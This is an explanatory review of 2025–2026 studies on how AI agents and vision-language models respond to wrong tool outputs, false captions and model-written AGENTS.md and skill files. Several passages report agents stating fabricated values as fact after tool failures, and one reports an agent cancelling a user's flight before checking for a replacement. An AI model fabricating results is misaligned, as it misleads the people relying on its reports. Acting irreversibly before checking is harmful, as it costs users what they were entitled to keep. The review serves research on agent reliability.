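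Llama scored 2.9 without evidence, probably because empty searches can themselves make an agent fail, a known weakness of this baseline. Qwen answered 73 of 300 questions correctly when asked directly, and 60 inside the agent loop without evidence. The baseline is more reliable for GPT-4o, which still scored 52.7 without evidence, though on only 100 questions.

Bad evidence did much more harm when it persisted. When only the first search returned one of the question's distractor pages and later searches worked normally, Qwen scored 39.1, above the 22.3 it scored without evidence. When every search returned such pages, it scored 9.5. A single bad result at the start affected GPT-4o much less than Qwen, but GPT-4o also failed when bad results continued.

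Zhang and colleagues also tested two fixes when 30% to 70% of the evidence was misleading. The first, a warning that the tool might be unreliable, raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The second ran each search twice and replaced the result with "no results" when the two versions disagreed. For Qwen, this filter blocked every misleading passage but raised scores by at most 5.9 points. It lowered Llama's scores by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

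A filter can remove bad evidence, but the model then has to answer from what it knows. At the highest level of misleading evidence, filtering raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 points on the questions it could answer directly and lowered it by 1.3 points on the rest. The filter therefore helps mainly on questions where the agent least needed a tool.

### When a check returns the same error

Rechecking a tool's result is useful only if the check can provide new information. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks over small tables. In one task, the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table shows Store B highest, at $450,000, but the tool returns Store A with the same amount. The table stays unchanged, so an agent that rereads the rows can find the right answer. Checking whether $450,000 is a reasonable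 amount would not help, because the amount is correct.

On 118 tasks, a GPT model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when the results returned to it were correct, depending on the software that ran the agent. False results lowered its success rate by 26 to 39 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate generally fell less, from 97–100% to 68–85% on a smaller set of numerical tasks. Some runs delivered no altered result, so these drops understate the effect on the runs that did.

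Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking answers, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a tool error that appeared only once. A single attempt succeeded 89% of the time. A second attempt with no mention of the first answer raised this to 100%. Passing the first answer to a second agent and asking it to verify gave 90%, and a longer checklist gave 97%. The retry without the first answer did so well because the tool had stopped failing by the time it began.

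The weak result for the verifying agent may come partly from the automatic scoring. On 20 tasks, half of them newly written, it got 80% from the automatic scorer and 100% from human raters. The evidence therefore does not show that asking for verification is worse than starting again. A more tightly controlled test on 24 questions about public tables found almost no difference between retrying and reviewing. With correct evidence in the second stage, the retry was right in 48 of 48 runs and the review in 47 of 48. With fully altered evidence, neither was right in any run.

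In a further test, the tool could fail repeatedly, so a check could also return altered evidence. In 101 of 1,572 runs, agents adopted the wrong answer after a relevant check. In 78 of these, every check had returned altered evidence. In the other 23, at least one check was clean, but Tao and Yin could automatically identify the correct answer in the evidence from only one run. In most of the 101 runs, therefore, the checks had not given the agent a clear correction.

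Checking also took time, because a second attempt raised the average run from about 17 seconds to 36. A faster design might send the agent straight to the original rows, although that would not help if the rows were wrong.

### How often real tools return wrong results

All three experiments inserted the errors on purpose, so they measure what an agent does after a wrong result. They cannot show how often wrong results occur or whether tools do more harm than good overall. The figures from Yang and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how bad a tool would have to be to cause net harm.

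Let $e$ be the share of wrong returns, $c$ the model's accuracy with correct returns, $w$ its accuracy with wrong ones, and $k$ its accuracy without the tool. The tool raises average accuracy as long as

$$(1-e)c + ew > k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{c-k}{c-w}$$

For search, the six models in the prompt test had $c$ = 94.2% and an average $k$ of about 52.7%. They adopted 75.4% of the plausible errors, so $w$ was between zero and 24.6%. Search would therefore lower their average accuracy only if the share of wrong results exceeded a threshold between 44% and 60%. For code, $c$ was 99.8%, $k$ was about 85.7% and $w$ was at most 59.8%, so the threshold is much lower, between 14% and 35%. A real code executor makes arithmetic mistakes far less often than that.

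The search threshold is probably too generous, because the experimenters made sure that the results in the correct-return condition contained the right answer, and ordinary search results often don't. A tool that helps on average also still flips some right answers to wrong ones. If 5% of search returns carried a plausible error and the override rate was 56.4%, a model would lose about 2.8% of the answers it would otherwise have got right.

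Evidence on naturally occurring errors has begun to appear, but it does not yet show how often they happen. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biology databases and other scientific tools that agents can use through a shared platform. It confirmed 91 failures in which the call appeared to succeed but the agent received incomplete or altered information without being told. The most common problem was missing data. For example, a service might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent would then describe them as all the records. The 91 failures came from 198 test cases, but the tests targeted suspected defects, so the 46% failure rate does not apply to ordinary calls.

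Even the test environments for agents contain such faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports seven defects among 34 tools meant to change stored data, across four benchmarks. In a clinical benchmark, one tool returned a success message to the agent for each record update, although by design it wrote nothing.

### Errors with and without a warning

An agent can notice an empty field or an error message by reading the result, but to notice a number that has the right type and is wrong, it needs some independent idea of the answer.

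*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to explicit error messages and to plausible wrong values, in 1,920 trials with six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Agents treated the returned result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false alarms would have occurred at that rate in all trials, the error message itself alerted agents in about 88% of the trials without a false alarm, and the wrong value in only about 44%.

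Despite these figures, a single wrong value had too small an effect on the finished task to distinguish from the normal variation between runs. Two runs of the same task without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The fault occurred once, usually early, and later calls worked normally, so the small effect fits the recovery that Zhang and colleagues saw when good evidence followed bad.

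In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with tool faults, using real files and databases, for a total of 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. These errors were most common when a tool returned only part of the data, occurring in up to 38% of runs. When a tool refused access outright, the agent usually admitted failure. Adding a separate monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' outputs and told the agent what to correct reduced these errors from 17.3% to 10.8%.

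Added instructions helped when a tool returned no value, but not when it returned a wrong one. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value the tool had not returned, or made up a reason for its absence, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence that named a failure state for the agent to report reduced this about tenfold. In Kraishan's trials, a line asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection. The results probably differ because permission to report a missing value solves most of the problem when the value is visibly missing, but does not help an agent recognise a wrong value.

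Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that the rate of confident errors was 8.3 points higher when agents could not reason step by step, and reasoning helped the Qwen models in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than their ordinary versions, but changed their plans more often. Kraishan judged detection from what the agent wrote after receiving the result, so a reasoning model that privately doubted the result and acted on that doubt may have counted as not noticing. The Qwen traces show that the gap between private doubt and visible warning can be wide.

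### Facts that change, and newer models

Reasonable caution about outdated knowledge doesn't fully explain why agents adopt errors from search results. Following a search result is often right, because it may be more recent than the model's training, and agents did adopt more errors on fast-changing facts (76.6%) than on facts that never change (59.7%). But the override rate was almost the same for both, at 56.1% for fast-changing facts and 53.9% for unchanging ones. For example, all 14 models knew that the first animal to orbit the Earth was the dog Laika, but several answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

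The objection still holds in a weaker form. On their own, the models answered only 54.7% of the questions correctly, and they had no certain way to identify which answers were right. A careful person might also accept an answer if the search results supported it and never mentioned another. How far to follow a source depends on how reliable it is compared with one's own judgment, and the experimenters had removed every result that would have revealed a disagreement. The code results are harder to justify this way, because GPT-5.4-nano could solve nearly all the problems but still adopted 43.8% of the numbers whose sign was reversed.

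There is little evidence on the most capable models. Yang and colleagues tested their four stronger models only on the search task, Zhang and colleagues' strongest model was GPT-4o, and Kraishan used Claude Haiku 4.5 and older open models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer ones. It covers 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or query the other, for reasons that include a failed tool or conflicting evidence. In one pair, the evidence conflicts because a file's own data gives its version as 2024 and the official registry gives 2025.

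The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models stayed below 50%. Skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at stopping. These scores also cover vague instructions and missing information, so they do not measure how often a false result misleads an agent. The results do show that a warning can come too late to help once an agent has acted. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed, and although they reported the problem accurately, the user had already lost the seat.

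## Captions and image tools given to models that can see

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, often accept another program's wrong description of a picture, even though they can check it against the picture itself. An agent that receives a false search result often has only its memory to check it against. Other descriptions help vision-language models, sometimes raising their scores by more than ten points.

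### Answers before and after each tool call

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each image-tool call separately. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, answered multiple-choice questions about pictures, many of them large photographs in which the relevant detail is tiny. It had six tools: two for finding objects and one each for outlining them, reading printed text, cropping the picture and estimating depth. Just before and just after each call, the experimenters made the model choose an answer based on what it had so far. These forced answers did not affect the rest of the run.

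Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer right and 9.9% turned a right answer wrong, a net gain of only about 300 correct answers. The other 78.3% changed nothing.

The 78.3% overstates how many calls were useless, because a call can help later, for example when a crop makes the next tool more accurate. Some of the flips may also have little to do with what the tool returned, because a model that is almost undecided between two options may switch after any added text. The experiment did not include a neutral message to measure how often that happens.

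To find out whether tool errors caused the harm, Liu and colleagues had another vision-language model check 1,000 of the calls against the pictures. It judged 802 of the outputs checkable. In 309 of these, the tool was wrong and the agent had been right beforehand. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 cases (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the calls.

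The estimate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If the agent was right before about 71% of all calls, which is its final accuracy, then tool outputs overall turned about 14% of right answers wrong (9.9 divided by 71). On that assumption, outputs judged wrong were no more harmful than outputs in general, so either much of the harm came from something other than the agent believing an error, or the checking was too noisy to identify the errors.

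A controlled test gives much clearer evidence that a false report can override what a model sees. The experimenters took photographs in which people had labeled the objects and asked the model whether a given object was visible. They also gave the model an invented detector report, which said either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found no such object.

| Average probability of answering "yes" | Report: object found | Report: object not found |
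|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Prompt to distrust tools that contradict the picture | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The object was present every time, but the false report made "no" the more likely answer on average. The sceptical prompt recovered less than half of the loss. The test had no condition without a report, so part of the fall from 0.993 may come from losing the true report, which could have raised the model's confidence above what the picture alone would give. The sceptical prompt did no harm when the report was true, but the test never included cases where the object was absent or so small that the detector deserved more trust than the model's own view.

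### A gate in front of the tools

Since the model discounted a false report so poorly after reading it, Liu and colleagues tried to keep low-value reports out. Their gate is a small separate program that either lets a proposed call run or returns a fixed message that the call was skipped. In principle it should decide by the value of information, the difference the call makes to the chance of a correct final answer:

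$$\text{VoI} = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{execute}) - P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{skip})$$

If the agent would answer correctly 70% of the time with a call and 75% without it, the call's value is −5 points, and the gate should skip it even if it took no time or tokens. A call with positive value is worth making only when the gain outweighs the time and tokens it uses.

Past runs don't show this value directly, because each one shows the result of either making a call or skipping it, never both. The gate therefore learns from a proxy. A past call counts as worth making only if the forced answer was wrong before it and right after it, and the agent's final answer was also right. All other calls count as not worth making, so the proxy groups harmful calls with harmless but useless ones and with calls whose benefit came a few steps later.

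The gate uses a shortened record of the run and the proposed call, but not the image, to predict whether the call is worthwhile. A standard program converts this text into 384 numbers, and the gate adds nine simple facts, such as the step number, the type of tool and whether the agent has already used it. Logistic regression, a basic statistical method, turns these inputs into a probability, and the call runs if the probability is at least 0.5. The predictions are weak. Given one worthwhile call and one that isn't, the gate ranks the worthwhile one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

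| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, all calls run | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| With a gate trained on other questions | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| With a gate trained on the test sets | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| No gate, told to use tools sparingly | 69.8% | 2.40 | 99% |
| No gate, told to judge each call's worth | 60.0% | 5.88 | 126% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, all calls run | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
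| With a gate trained on other questions | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |
| With a gate trained on the test sets | 73.9% | not given | 63% |

Gates trained on other questions removed 63% of the smaller model's calls and 85% of the larger model's, with almost no change in accuracy. That saving is solid, but the 1.65-point gain in the third row is less convincing. For four of the five test sets, the number of runs used for training equals the number of test questions or is within three of it, so the gate had probably learned from most of those questions. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

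When prompted to judge for itself whether each call was worthwhile, the agent made more than twice as many calls and lost almost 11 points.

The study has no baseline without tools, but raising the gate's threshold to 0.7 comes close to one. At that setting, the smaller model made only 0.31 calls per question and scored 71.5%, slightly more than with all its calls. The larger model made 0.05 calls per question and lost less than a point. The tools therefore added almost nothing to the average score on these questions, as would happen if helpful and harmful flips were nearly equal in number. The tools may still be essential for a minority of questions with small print or tiny objects.

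### "Blind faith in text"

An earlier paper, *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), traced such errors to a general preference for words over pictures, which it called "blind faith in text". The study gave ten models questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most of these, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions to go with each picture, a true one that was enough to answer the question and a similar false one that supported a wrong answer. The models were also given a warning, placed before the description, that the text might contain errors.

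The table shows accuracy with the picture alone, followed by accuracy with the picture and the false description.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 87.0% → 84.6% | 56.3% → 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 85.0% → 73.6% | 58.9% → 41.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% → 51.6% | 69.4% → 38.2% | 52.3% → 23.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 90.5% → 57.5% | 55.4% → 28.9% |
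| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 28.7% | 53.6% → 10.0% | 35.8% → 19.7% |

The damage varies so much between models that "blind faith" describes only some of them. Deng and colleagues also examined questions for which a model gave one answer from the picture alone and another from the text alone. When the text was false and the model then chose one of these two answers, LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the text's answer 86% of the time on photographs, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet.

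This could matter in practice because a phishing site can put one company's name in its code while its visible page imitates another. When the code contained a misleading name, the open model Molmo-7B identified the brand correctly on 41.4% of web pages, down from 87.4%, while GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall.

Instructions did little here too. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its preference for the text only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Another model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more often when the text came before the image. The paper suggests that the preference arises because these models learn from far more text than pictures, and it offers a mathematical argument that such an imbalance can make a model less accurate on pictures. It did not test this explanation by varying the mix of text and pictures in a model's original training.

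In one of the paper's own results, models tended to follow the picture when they were confident about what it showed and uncertain about the text, and to follow the text when they were more confident about the text. This doesn't fit a fixed preference for text.

### Weighing text against image

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) turned this observation into a formula that predicts which source a model will follow. They used 2,765 questions for which the text $t$ supports one answer, $a_T$, and the image $v$ supports another, $a_V$. For instance, a passage might describe the sky as gray while the photograph shows it blue. Two of the three question sets and their misleading passages came from Deng and colleagues.

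The model's preference $S$ is the logarithm of the odds it gives the text's answer against the image's answer. It is positive when the model favours the text, negative when it favours the image, and zero when the two are level. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the odds after seeing both sources are

$$\frac{P(a_T \mid t,v)}{P(a_V \mid t,v)} = \frac{P(t,v \mid a_T)}{P(t,v \mid a_V)} \times \frac{P(a_T)}{P(a_V)}$$

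The next step assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the text and the image are independent pieces of evidence. Then $P(t,v \mid a)$ splits into $P(t \mid a) \times P(v \mid a)$, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

$$S = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(t \mid a_T)}{P(t \mid a_V)}}_{e_T} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(v \mid a_T)}{P(v \mid a_V)}}_{e_V} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a_T)}{P(a_V)}}_{\pi_0}$$

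Here $e_T$ is the evidence from the text, $e_V$ is the evidence from the image, and $\pi_0$ is the prior, the model's preference when given only the question. The image evidence is normally negative because it favours the other answer.

All three can be measured. The experimenters gave the model the question alone to get $\pi_0$. With the text added, the preference should be $e_T + \pi_0$, so subtracting the prior leaves $e_T$, and the image works the same way. Real models may count one kind of evidence for more than the other when they combine them, so the final rule has two weights:

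$$S = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Qwen3.5-4B's results on a set of real-world scenes show how this works. Averaged over the questions, the text evidence was 4.77, the image evidence −1.65 and the prior −0.10. The fitted weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images. Using the unrounded figures,

$$S = 0.477 \times 4.768 + 0.707 \times (-1.653) - 0.102 = 2.27 - 1.17 - 0.10 = 1.00$$

A preference of 1.00 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%, for the text's answer. The model gives each unit of image evidence about one and a half times the weight of a unit of text evidence, but it still follows the text because the text supplies almost three times as much evidence. With equal weights of 0.707, the probability would be 89%, so this model's bias towards images makes it follow the text less often.

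The same weights can produce the opposite choice when the text is less convincing. If a vaguer passage gave evidence of 2, the preference would be 0.95 − 1.17 − 0.10 = −0.32, and the model would choose the image with a probability of 58%.

### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence by blurring the images to different degrees and replacing a growing share of the words in the passages with random ones. They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the model's preference on new questions where both were damaged. The table gives R² (the share of the variation in preferences that the rule accounts for) and the range of two ratios across the three question sets. A weight ratio below 1 means the model weights images more heavily.

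| Model | R² | Text weight ÷ image weight | Text evidence ÷ image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.87 | 0.97–1.03 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.58–0.68 | 1.5–3.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.76 | 0.80–0.90 | 1.3–3.0 |

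In the four main models (the first four rows), R² was 0.69 to 0.86. Two simpler rules did worse, with 0.45 to 0.61 for following whichever source was more convincing by itself and 0.48 to 0.72 for giving both sources a full weight of 1. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources. When the experimenters damaged the sources in new ways, by blacking out parts of the images and making the passages vaguer, the old weights predicted the main models' preferences almost as well as newly fitted weights, or slightly better.

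In every row the text supplied more evidence than the image, as expected when the passage states one answer outright and the model has to work out the other from the picture. Most of the apparent blind faith in text can therefore come from how the tests were built. The errors can still do harm, because captions and tool reports also state things outright. But a model's tendency to follow text in one test may not carry over to a task where the text is vaguer or the picture clearer.

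All seven models are small and open, and the measure is indirect because it scores two given answers instead of letting the model write its own. When the four main models reasoned first and then picked one of the two answers, their choice agreed with the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time. The rule also predicts only which source a model will follow, not which one is right.

### False captions and stronger models

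Tests on newer reasoning models gave similar results. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed a false caption before questions about counting and object positions. All five open models they tested, each trained to reason before answering, became less accurate. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy, with Gemini 3.1 Pro losing the least. These stronger models often identified the conflict between the caption and the image but did not resolve it consistently. In one case, a model treated a cooler in the picture as the "bucket" in the caption.

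Open models were somewhat more likely to resist a false caption when they had been more confident of the right answer before seeing it, as the Bayesian rule would predict. The experimenters paired each question on which a model resisted the caption with each one on which it gave in. In 64% to 73% of pairs, the model had initially given the right answer a higher probability on the question where it resisted. That is better than chance, but too weak to predict which captions will mislead a model, and the method requires knowing the right answer.

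Adding "But I might be wrong" after a false caption restored some of the lost accuracy. True captions raised accuracy, but adding the same words after them lowered it. The disclaimer made the models rely less on the caption, whether it was true or false. Training a model on a mixture of questions with no caption, a true caption or a false caption worked better. The mixture was meant to keep the model from doing well by always relying on captions or always ignoring them. The trained model scored almost as well with false captions as with none.

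### Which pictures benefit from a caption

*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary captions, whereas the experiments above used captions written to contain or contradict the answer. It is a collection of real exam questions in 18 languages, and 11,457 of the questions come with an image. For every image, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a caption and a text-recognition program extracted any words. Two models answered the questions both with the image alone and with the image, caption and extracted words together.

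| Type of image (questions) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text (257) | 76.3% → 79.8% | 85.2% → 83.7% |
| Formula (487) | 34.9% → 37.3% | 68.3% → 68.7% |
| Graph (733) | 44.3% → 45.2% | 67.9% → 68.2% |
| Figure (6,178) | 34.0% → 34.8% | 51.3% → 50.0% |
| Photo (631) | 53.9% → 54.1% | 75.8% → 74.3% |
| Diagram (2,182) | 38.0% → 37.9% | 59.4% → 59.6% |
| Map (392) | 48.0% → 46.7% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
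| Table (597) | 40.9% → 34.6% | 76.0% → 76.1% |
| Average over languages | 36.9% → 36.8% | 55.7% → 54.8% |

Both models gained slightly on graphs and formulas. Qwen gained 0.9 points on graphs, or about seven questions, and 2.4 points on formulas, or about twelve. Both models generated their answers with some randomness, so differences this small could be due to chance. The loss of 6.3 points on tables, about 38 questions, is harder to attribute to chance.

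Gemini answered 76% of the table questions correctly from the image, so it could evidently read tables far better than Qwen, yet Qwen did worse with Gemini's captions than without them. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the added text was noisy or failed to capture the structure of the image. A table's meaning depends on which row and column each number belongs to, and extracting the words as a single stream can lose those positions. A formula or a line of print loses much less when converted to text. The experiment always added the caption and the extracted words together, so it can't show which of them made Qwen's answers worse.

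### Descriptions a model writes for itself

Larger gains came from a method that gives the model no new information. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with models that take sound and video as well as text. The model first described the sound or video in words. In a second pass, it answered the question with both the recording and its description in the input.

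Adding a description raised Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's average score on four tests of sound and video from 55.7 to 63.2, and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 56.4 to 64.0. In a breakdown by type of sound, the score of the larger of two small Gemma 4 models rose from 27.1 to 40.5. Letting that model reason about its answer a second time, without a description, raised its score only to 31.4, so extra computing time explains only part of the gain.

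The description contains only what the model had already heard or seen, so its benefit must come from the form of the information. An and colleagues found that while the model was writing its answer, words in the input received much more attention than pieces of sound or video, even when the words were irrelevant to the question. In a separate check, the models could often report what a recording contained but still fail a question that depended on that content. Putting the content into words made it easier for the model to use. The same attention to words is presumably why false captions are so effective at misleading models.

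Performance fell when the experimenters replaced the sound or video with the model's own description instead of supplying both. A description leaves things out, and without the original the model can't recover them or notice a mistake. Correct descriptions of the sound, which came with the test data, raised accuracy by 13 points from a baseline of 35%, while the best of the model's own descriptions raised it by up to 8. Errors and omissions in the model's descriptions probably account for the difference.

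### What separates help from harm

Descriptions help most when they put into words input that the model uses poorly, such as sound. They help least when the model already reads images well, which is why captions hardly changed Gemini's results in *Kaleidoscope*. Whether a description keeps the information needed to answer the question matters more than how skilled the program writing it is, as the tables show.

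A caption also provides less independent evidence than it seems to. The Bayesian rule treats text and image as separate sources, but a caption comes from the same picture, so whatever makes the picture hard to read can mislead both the model that writes the caption and the model that uses it. Suppose a blurred 3 on a receipt looks like an 8, and the model favours 8 with a log-odds of 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. A second model captions the same blur as "8", which adds 4 to the log-odds. The total of 5 gives odds of about 148 to 1, although both readings come from the same blurred image. This is less likely if the two models have different weaknesses, but these experiments did not test how often it happens.

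The break-even formula for search and code tools, $(c-k)/(c-w)$, also gives a rough limit on the share of captions that can be false before captions make answers worse overall. For Qwen2-VL-7B on photographs, Deng and colleagues report accuracy of 85.5% with the image alone ($k$), 92.8% with true text ($c$) and 50.8% with false text ($w$). False text therefore lowers this model's accuracy by almost five times as much as true text raises it, and the limit is 7.3/42.0, or about 17%.

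They then trained the same model on 1,000 examples that included true, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy rose to 82.7% with false text but fell to 87.0% with true text, and it was 84.2% without text. The limit rises to about 66%, but it now rests on differences of only a few points. The trained model also makes less use of good descriptions. When both models are given captions, the untrained one scores higher if fewer than about 15% of the captions are false, and the trained one scores higher if more are. The 66% and 15% figures assume that every caption states an answer to the question. Many ordinary captions don't mention what the question is about, and for those the choice between the two models depends more on how well each one reads the picture.

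## Guidance files that models write for coding agents

Models now write many of the guidance files that give coding agents advice on how to work. An agent often reads such a file before determining whether the advice suits its task, and good advice for one task can be useless or wrong for the next.

### Repository files and skills

Guidance files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md sit at the top level of a repository, the folder that holds a software project's code. Many of them describe the project's folders, commands and conventions. An agent runs in a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Many harnesses have a command that makes the agent explore the repository and draft the file itself, and the companies that make agents recommend using it.

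A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, such as building a pivot table or estimating flood risk from river data. It contains a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. Most harnesses first show the agent only the name and a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the rest if the skill looks relevant. A skill can therefore fail because its advice is bad or because the agent never reads it.

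*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, some probably listed in more than one place. It rated the average quality of public skills at 6.2 out of 12.

### Four agents with and without a repository file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature in a real Python project, and an agent succeeded only if its code passed every test.

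The first 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, an established set based on 11 popular projects. None of those projects had a guidance file, and models probably know popular code from training. The researchers therefore built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added such files. Each agent tried every task once without a file and once with a file that a model had written using the harness's recommended command. On the new tasks, each agent also made a third attempt with the developers' file.

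| Comparison | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file or none, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written file or none, new tasks | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file or none, new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |
| Developers' file or model-written file, new tasks | +4.4 points | 0.038 | about the same |

The p-value on the new tasks was 0.37, meaning that if the files had no effect on success, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. The experiment therefore does not prove that model-written files lower accuracy. The p-value implies a plausible range for the true effect from a loss of about six points to a gain of about two. The rise in cost is much more certain, because it occurred in all four pairings on both sets of tasks.

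The evidence that the developers' files work better than the model-written ones is also weaker than its p-value suggests. This is one of four comparisons, and if the four were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about 14% of the time. The paper's introduction puts the advantage at 7%, but the two changes from the baseline add up to 4.4 points. The text also gives 19% as the maximum rise in cost from the developers' files, but according to the cost figures 19% is the average, and GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%.

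### Why more work brought little gain

The agents followed the guidance files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Agents given a file also ran more tests, did more searches and read more files. Model-written files added an average of 2.5 steps per task on SWE-bench Lite and 3.9 on the new tasks. GPT-5.2 also wrote 22% more reasoning on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on the new tasks.

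Much of this extra work probably repeated things the agents could do without help. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Without a guidance file, it finds the date code, corrects it and runs the date tests. If a file recommends running every test in the project, the agent makes the same correction but has to wait for hundreds of results and read them.

The descriptions of the repository did not save time either. Three of the models included such an overview in 95% to 100% of the files they wrote, but Gloaguen and colleagues found no meaningful reduction in the number of steps agents took to reach the code that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the guidance file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already placed it in the input. Files written by stronger models were not reliably better. They raised the success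 of the two weaker models by 2% on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by 3% on the new tasks.

The tests did not measure everything a developer might want from such a file, such as code that follows the project's naming rules and security practices. Models also know Python's tools well, so a file might help more with a less common language. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that an agent cannot find elsewhere in the project.

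### Skills that agents wrote for themselves

The results for self-written skills look much worse. Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks from eight fields, each with skills that people had selected and checked. They ran each of 18 harness-model pairings on every task three times with these skills and three times without. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

For three of the pairings, they also tested skills that the agent wrote. An agent first saw the task and wrote a guide for solving tasks of that type, but was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then attempted the task in a new session, with that guide instead of the curated skills.

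| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents with self-written skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills, while curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. An earlier version of the paper, which tested five pairings with older models, reported an average loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills. In that version, the agent wrote down useful procedures and then worked on the task in the same session. The change in method may explain part of the larger loss.

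Bad advice was only one cause of the losses. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen mainly for their extreme results. In 10 of the 12 they report for Codex and Gemini CLI, the two pairings with the largest losses, the agent never opened or mentioned the guide, so the guide's advice could not have misled it. Missing runs may explain a little of the losses because, if they count as failures, they could lower the score by up to 1.1 points for Codex and 3.1 for Gemini CLI. The rest must come from guides that agents read in other runs, or from other differences between the two sets of runs.

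With Claude Code, writing the guide sometimes took time away from the task. In one case, the task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The first agent made a correct conversion while preparing the guide, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

In another case, an agent wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the second agent used the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the original task may have been ambiguous, because ten days later the benchmark's maintainers changed the automatic grader to accept the millimetre reading too.

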